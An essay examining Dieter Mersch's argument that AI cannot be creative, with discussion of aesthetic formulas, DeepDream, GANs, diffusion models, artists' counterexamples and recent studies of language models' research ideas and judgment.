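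Another limitation of Sims's program supports Mersch more. The program changed the rules, but a person decided which changes were worth keeping, by looking at each batch of pictures and choosing the ones the program would vary next.

### Do people only rework what they know?

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman wrote that "the making is a remaking". If so, it is not obvious why a painter who has studied thousands of paintings counts as creating, while a program trained on the same paintings only recombines them.

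Mersch does not claim that people create out of nothing, an idea he connects with the nineteenth-century cult of genius. He accepts that we can imagine only what we have perceived, but calls this "only half true". He replies that every human design also expresses something foreign or utopian that one cannot derive from its materials, and adds that a construction never contains the full explanation of the principles behind it. He returned to the question in *Kann KI Kunst?*, which has a section on creation from nothing and creation as remaking.

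It is hard to see how anyone could use this reply as a criterion. One would have to examine how a work came about and not only the finished work, because Mersch himself considers it senseless to ask people to guess whether a person or a program made something. But a picture from a neural network does not contain an explanation of itself either, and often nobody can supply one. Mersch answers that the network still consists of algorithms, even if no one can state the formula. He therefore treats a missing explanation as a sign of creativity when a person made the work, but only as a sign of our ignorance when a machine did, which assumes the difference he is trying to establish.

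Makers cannot reliably tell whether their own work is new either. In 1976 an American court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the melody of "My Sweet Lord" from an older song, "He's So Fine".

The reply is also hard to reconcile with ordinary human creativity. Johann Sebastian Bach wrote a new cantata for most Sundays in his first years in Leipzig, largely in forms he had inherited. Most detective novels and folk songs do not change what a novel or a song is. If creativity requires a break like Malevich's, hardly any of this work qualifies. But if every human design contains a little of what Mersch means, then so does a routine greeting card, and the criterion separates only people from machines, not creative work from uncreative work. Mersch is fairly open about this in the 2025 book, where he says that the answer depends on which concept of creativity or art one assumes,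 and that he wants to establish a strong concept of art.

Trogemann and colleagues also point out that Mersch calls humans and machines incomparable in an essay that compares them throughout. They think the two can be compared and differ in every essential respect. If Mersch only means that no common scale exists, he should not call machine creativity a "pale imitation" of the human kind, since this ranks them on a scale.

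The Cologne authors suggest reading Mersch's essay with photography in mind. An early critic of photography might have described the inside of a camera in great detail to prove that it would never produce art. The comparison is a good warning against drawing conclusions about pictures from the mechanism that made them. It is less effective against Mersch's claim about who creates, because we credit photographs to photographers, not cameras.

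### Studies of machine originality and judgment

Whether programs can tell valuable novelty from trivial novelty is partly an empirical question, and much of the recent evidence comes from scientific research, not art. In a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. But *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the models' initial advantage narrowed once people carried the ideas out. This fits Mersch's view that novelty is weak evidence of worth.

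Zhong and colleagues gave six language models the research literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They compared the proposals with papers published in the same fields between January and August 2026. As a human baseline, they measured how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. The models reached about 26% of that baseline in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. The models often arrived at the same problems as people but rarely at the same concrete approaches.

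Some models also produced repetitive proposals. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could choose its own topics in machine learning systems, its proposals scored 17% for diversity of ideas, against 85% for the human papers. The score rose to 53% when the researchers assigned topics and gave the model access to earlier proposals.

A low match with human papers is weak evidence against creativity, because a very original proposal might match none of them. However, Zhong and colleagues also had proposals reviewed by experts who did not know where they came from, and the ones that resembled no human paper got the worst reviews. This supports Mersch's premise that novelty is not enough, and suggests that much of the novelty in these proposals was trivial. It does not show that the novelty algorithms produce has to be trivial. At least four of the six models were small or older ones. The experts also judged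 by the standards of 2026, whereas Mersch thinks that people recognise valuable novelty only in retrospect.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) tested whether models can pick out their own best ideas. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small experiments and ranked them. A separate program attempted every experiment, and three other models assessed the results. They judged 194 experiments to be sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these to be also non-obvious and to go beyond the original paper. The models' first choices matched the assessors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke could not show that they did so more often than the experiment each model had written first.

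This result is some evidence for the gap Mersch describes between producing and judging. But he could hardly rely on it, because the assessors were also algorithms, which he argues cannot judge. The result also does not show whether human researchers rank their own ideas any better.

The strongest evidence for machine judgment comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and the same coding program ran the experiments for everyone. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best of their attempts served as the human standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as this standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

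The model chose which experiment to try next without a rule for making that choice, which counts against any claim that algorithms cannot judge which of their ideas are promising. But this is not reflective judgment in Kant's sense, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and fixed in advance how to score the results, whereas the judges in Brancusi's case had no such scoring method.

None of these studies tests the premise that judgment needs a place in a society and its history. Mersch calls the products of machine learning "contextless", which was already doubtful in 2020 and is harder to defend now that language models learn from records of human argument and answer people's objections every day. He could reply that this is not real participation in a society, but to make that claim testable, he would have to specify what a participant does that these programs do not.

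## The artworks Mersch discusses and the replies from artists

Mersch also applies his distinction between producing and judging to the history of computer art. He describes it as a series of attempts to put aesthetic judgment into a program, and he thinks a person ended up doing the judging every time.

### Measuring beauty

In 1933 the American mathematician George David Birkhoff proposed that the aesthetic value of an object is its order divided by its complexity, M = O/C. He gave exact rules for polygons. A square has a complexity of 4, because its sides lie on four straight lines. Its order is 6: 1 point for symmetry about a vertical axis, 1 for balance, 2 for looking the same after every quarter turn and 2 for having only horizontal and vertical sides. Its value is 6/4, or 1.5, the highest of the 90 polygons that Birkhoff rated. Other rectangles look the same only after a half turn,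 so their order is 5 and their value is 1.25.

The German philosopher Max Bense later replaced order and complexity with quantities from Claude Shannon's information theory. His formula is M = R/H, where H is the average information per sign and R is the redundancy, the proportion by which H falls short of its maximum. Suppose a drawing contains four kinds of mark. If all four are equally frequent, H is 2 bits, and R and M are both zero. If their frequencies are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, H is 1.75 bits, R is 0.125 and M is about 0.07. M grows without limit as the frequency of one kind of mark approaches 1.

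In *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence*, Mersch objects that Bense's formula favours the recognisable and rules out an excess of creativity from the start. The example supports this objection. He also says the theory puts the ideal ratio at around 37%, which he considers fictitious. Neither formula has such an ideal, since both values keep rising with order or redundancy. The figure probably comes from a related calculation, which is mathematically sound but doesn't measure beauty. A sign with frequency p contributes −p log p to the average information, and this contribution is greatest when p is about 37%.

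Georg Nees, who showed computer drawings in Stuttgart in 1965, let a program choose points, directions and lengths at random within set limits. A plotter then drew the lines. In one of his drawings, small squares begin in neat rows and gradually slide and tilt into disorder. Mersch points out that Nees did not accept every result. He stopped the machine when the complexity got out of hand, which he judged by eye, not by a formula.

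Mersch adds that random numbers generated by rules lack the radical openness of chance in John Cage's music. But Cage also followed fixed procedures when he tossed coins, and for *HPSCHD* (1969) he and Lejaren Hiller used a computer to do the equivalent. Trogemann and colleagues reply that what artists use chance for matters more than how they produce it, which seems right.

Frieder Nake, another pioneer, had defended aesthetic measurement in the 1960s. In an email discussion published in 2012, he recalled listeners who told him that such judgments need a living, experienced human being, and he admitted that he had come to see the attempt as vain. "Human values are different from instrumental measures", he wrote. Mersch relies on this admission because it comes from someone who knew the mathematics and had wanted the project to succeed. It is good evidence against the formulas of the 1960s,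 but it is an opinion and does not prove that no program could ever judge.

Mersch also concludes that early computer art failed. This does not follow, because Nees's drawings can be interesting even if Bense's formula is useless. The Cologne authors say that nobody takes the old measures seriously any more, and that the drawings introduced a program that represents a whole space of possible pictures for an artist to explore.

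### DeepDream

In 2015 the Google engineer Alexander Mordvintsev found a way to make pictures with a network built to recognise them. In such a network, the first layer detects simple patterns like edges, later layers detect combinations of these patterns, and the last layer assigns probabilities to labels such as "dog". Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another, until most of the labels are right.

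DeepDream leaves these weights fixed and changes the picture. The user supplies a photograph, perhaps of clouds, and chooses a layer. The program runs the photograph through the network and records how strongly the units in that layer respond. It then calculates which small change to each pixel would strengthen the responses, makes those changes and repeats the process. A patch of cloud that faintly resembles a dog's snout becomes more like one with each round. Dogs appear often because the usual training collection contains pictures of more than a hundred breeds.

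Mersch calls the results "psychedelic kitsch". He gives fuller reasons in *Kann KI Kunst?*, where he describes the pictures as ornaments whose patterns spread across the surface without dramatic composition. They remind him of Hieronymus Bosch, but he says Bosch painted the real terrors of a violent age, whereas the creatures in these pictures have no content beyond decoration.

Many viewers would agree with Mersch about the pictures. The procedure also fits his thesis, since the program only increases a number and has no way to measure whether the picture has improved. But Mordvintsev thought of using a recognition network for a purpose it wasn't built for. Mersch says the creativity in machine art lies in the design of the algorithms, so he could credit Mordvintsev with an inventive step and still dislike the pictures.

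### The Portrait of Edmond de Belamy

The *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy* (2018) shows a blurred man in a dark coat and white collar, roughly in the manner of an old master. The French group Obvious (Hugo Caselles-Dupré, Pierre Fautrel and Gauthier Vernier) trained a program on about 15,000 portraits from the fourteenth to the twentieth century. They used it to produce eleven portraits of the invented Belamy family, whose name is a pun on that of Ian Goodfellow, who invented the method. Part of the algorithm's formula appears where a painter would sign. Christie's estimated the picture at $7,000 to $10,000 and sold it in New York for $432,500.

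The method is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which pits two neural networks against each other. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture. The discriminator, D, receives either a real portrait, x, or a picture from the generator, and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between adjusting D to increase the following quantity and adjusting G to reduce it, where E stands for the average:

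E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The discriminator gets better at telling real portraits from generated ones, while the generator gets better at producing pictures that the discriminator rates as real.

Mersch writes that both networks are "fed with the same stuff", which is wrong. In the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, only the discriminator receives the training pictures. The generator receives random numbers and changes only in response to the discriminator's feedback. It does not assemble pieces of old portraits, which weakens Mersch's description of its pictures as composites and plagiarism. But it still depends on the portraits, because the feedback carries information about what they look like.

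Mersch also mentions an accusation that Obvious did not create its own code. Trogemann and colleagues explain that the group adapted code that the artist Robbie Barrat had published under an open licence, and that Barrat's code was based on a program by Soumith Chintala of Facebook. They consider this normal practice in the field.

The error about the generator does not affect Mersch's main point about GANs, which is that "discriminating is not the same as judging". The discriminator would give a high score to a tedious picture that resembles the training portraits, and probably a low one to a great portrait in an unknown style. In this it is like the customs officers who taxed Brancusi's sculpture. The 2014 paper proves that ideal training would end with generated pictures that have the same statistical distribution as the real ones, so that the discriminator could only guess. This strengthens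 Mersch's case, because it means that a departure from the tradition counts as an error.

This does not apply to every GAN. Mersch mentions the "creative" version by the computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal but does not discuss how it differs. Its training also favours pictures that the discriminator cannot assign to a known style. This pushes the program away from existing styles, but only because Elgammal decided that it should, and a picture that is hard to classify may still be bad.

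People ultimately choose which generated pictures to show, and Mersch says that the evaluation lies with them. He does not think that buyers can settle whether the result is art. Richard Lloyd of Christie's held that something is art if people find it charged and inspiring, and Mersch compares this to deciding scientific questions by majority vote. The comparison is weak because Mersch himself says that people recognise an object as creative only once it has gained acceptance, whereas acceptance does not establish a scientific fact such as the mass of a planet.

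### Music, chess and Go

Mersch's musical examples include programs by the American composer David Cope. In 2019 Mersch correctly described Cope's Emily Howell as a virtual composer with a biography and a lifespan. In the later essay he writes "Emily Howell (EMI)", which confuses it with an earlier program. EMI, short for Experiments in Musical Intelligence, took apart works by composers such as Bach and recombined the parts into new works in the same style. Emily Howell drew on music that EMI had produced and developed its own style as Cope approved or rejected its output. EMI is a good example of the imitation Mersch criticises, while Emily Howell better illustrates his view that a person does the judging.

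Mersch also discusses a project to complete Beethoven's Tenth Symphony from a few sketches. The completed version premiered in Bonn in 2021. He finds the wish for a new Beethoven symphony more scandalous than the fake itself, because it treats Beethoven as if he had never died. This remark is about audiences, and the team's method is more relevant to his thesis, since the composer Walter Werzowa chose among many continuations that the program had generated.

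Mersch says that advocates of artificial creativity like to cite the victories of Deep Blue in chess and AlphaGo in Go. He objects that mathematics can define these games completely, and that chess requires elaborate combinatorics, not bold rule-breaking. A chess program never has to ask whether the game is worth playing, but Garry Kasparov did not break the rules of chess either, and people call his play creative. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played a move that commentators first took for a mistake and later admired. Such play is an example of what Boden calls exploratory creativity, which Mersch's contrast between combinatorics and rule-breaking excludes.

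Mersch contrasts such games with understanding a simple thought, making jokes and connecting apparently unrelated things, which he says require a kind of meaning that formal logic cannot capture. Language models can now explain jokes and connect apparently unrelated things without deriving sentences in a formal logic. These examples therefore no longer distinguish people from machines, unless one adds that the machine must really understand the joke.

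### The artists Mersch leaves out

Trogemann and colleagues agree that the pictures Mersch discusses can be called psychedelic kitsch, but they think he chose weak works. Many of these came from start-ups, advertising agencies, programmers and technology companies. The group's students in Cologne discussed at length why Belamy succeeded on the art market, but none wanted to make anything similar.

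One of their counterexamples is Ross Goodwin's *1 the Road* (2017). Goodwin trained a text-generating network on nearly 200 literary works, including books by Tom Wolfe and Hunter S. Thompson, and drove from New York to New Orleans in a Cadillac. A camera, a GPS receiver, a microphone and a clock sent data to a laptop, where the network turned them into a travelogue. A printer in the car printed the text on rolls of paper, recalling the long scroll on which Jack Kerouac typed *On the Road*. Some of the text is incoherent or repetitive. According to the commentary, the project was more about extending Goodwin's perception with a view from outside it than about whether he or the machine was the author.

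Another example is a collaboration between Barrat and the painter Ronan Barrot, who has painted small pictures of skulls for many years. Barrat trained a GAN on 450 of them. The network could then turn any list of, say, 128 numbers into a picture, and the two artists selected some of the results for a Paris exhibition in 2019. Barrot had crossed out the skull in painting number 81 with a large red X, probably the only skull in the series he treated this way. Trogemann and colleagues remark that outsiders do not know why he did it, and perhaps he does not either. They add that Barrot could draw on his life and culture, whereas the network had only the 450 pictures. Their point is close to Mersch's view, and the X is a fairly literal case of what he calls negativity.

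Mersch's essay already answers part of this criticism. He credits people with selecting the pictures and designing the algorithms, and Goodwin and Barrat did both, so their works do not show that machines can create. The Cologne authors do not claim that they do. But Mersch also calls digital art "exclusively ludic" and says that machine-made designs contain no social engagement. Andreas Greiner's *Jungle Memory* is a counterexample to these general claims. Greiner trained a network on thousands of photographs of forests and found that a few weeks of computing had used almost as much energy as one person in Germany uses in a year. He and Paul Rohlfs then planted a hornbeam in a museum garden. The tree must grow for about 80 years to absorb the emissions. The work examines its own medium, as Mersch thinks art should.

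In this case, Greiner does the reflecting. But even if Mersch is right about the limits of programs, those limits do not necessarily apply to an artist and a program together, unless the artist is also an algorithm, which Mersch denies.

The commentary's comparison with photography also counts against Mersch's complaint that machine art is an industry of speed and mass production. Charles Baudelaire made a similar complaint about photography in 1859, calling it an industry and a refuge for failed painters. People have since taken billions of careless photographs, but these have not made the careful ones any worse.

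Trogemann (2025), in *Kunst und KI*, is more cautious about current systems. He writes that they are too opaque for anyone to assess the field on a reasonably sound basis, and that judging their output would require understanding the training data and the software. Goodwin and Barrat could train their own networks, but an artist who pays for access to a large commercial model has much less control over it, which makes it harder to treat as material in the way the commentary recommends.

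### What *Kann KI Kunst?* adds

The 2025 book uses more recent examples. Mersch limits it to pictures, which he calls productions rather than works of art. According to the table of contents, he devotes nearly 60 pages to GANs and artists who use them, such as Mario Klingemann and Refik Anadol. Another 35 pages cover text-to-image generators, with sections on ChatGPT and other language models.

One of the new examples is *The Next Rembrandt* (2016), a portrait that Microsoft, Delft University of Technology and two Dutch museums produced from an analysis of 346 paintings. Mersch lists it as a GAN picture, but he describes a procedure that includes measuring faces and isolating eyes and mouths, which is not how a GAN works. He objects that another run would have produced another face, whereas we expect a work of art to have something compelling about it. But Edvard Munch made several versions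 of *The Scream*, so having alternatives cannot disqualify a picture. Mersch could answer that Munch decided when each version was finished, but he would then be relying on his argument about judgment.

Mersch's example of an image made with a text-to-image generator is Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'Opéra Spatial*, which won a prize for digital art in Colorado in 2022. He complains that such pictures revive conventions the avant-garde had discarded, including central perspective, storytelling and easy awe. This describes many of the pictures people were making at the time, but users can also ask for abstract ones.

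Allen said he needed at least 624 text prompts, after which he edited the picture in Photoshop. This does not fit Mersch's opening statement that such pictures arise without a human author, apart from the data and some choice among the results. Later in the introduction, Mersch acknowledges the human contribution but says he is mainly interested in what happens inside the machine. But Allen's prompts matter at least as much to the question of who created this picture. They also make it odd that Allen declared that AI had won and humans had lost.

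Mersch's account of GANs applies only partly to newer image generators. He writes that GANs are responsible for much of today's deep-learning art, a claim that was out of date by 2025. Stable Diffusion and later versions of DALL-E use diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to a captioned picture, and a network learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, guided by the user's text. The basic procedure has no discriminator, so Mersch's point about discriminators does not apply. What he gets wrong about the generator in a GAN would be nearly correct for a diffusion network, which does receive the training pictures, with noise added.

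Something like aesthetic judgment can enter a diffusion model through the choice of training data. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained early versions partly on pictures rated as attractive by another program, which had been trained on people's scores. This continues Birkhoff's project with statistics in place of a formula. It predicts roughly what people like, and does so better than Nake's experience would suggest. But Mersch rejects popular taste as a standard for art, and there is little reason to think that such a program would have identified *Black Square* as important in 1915.

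In a November 2026 interview with the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, Mersch called AI a mathematical machine and worried less about superintelligence than about human culture becoming mediocre, according to a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *AI真正危險不是超越人類 哲學家警告：人類文化恐走向平庸* (2026). Around 2020, he had similarly written that the results become less complex as their number grows. This empirical claim could be true even if machines can be creative. The repetitive research proposals that Zhong and colleagues found are some evidence for it, although the repetition depended partly on how people used the model.
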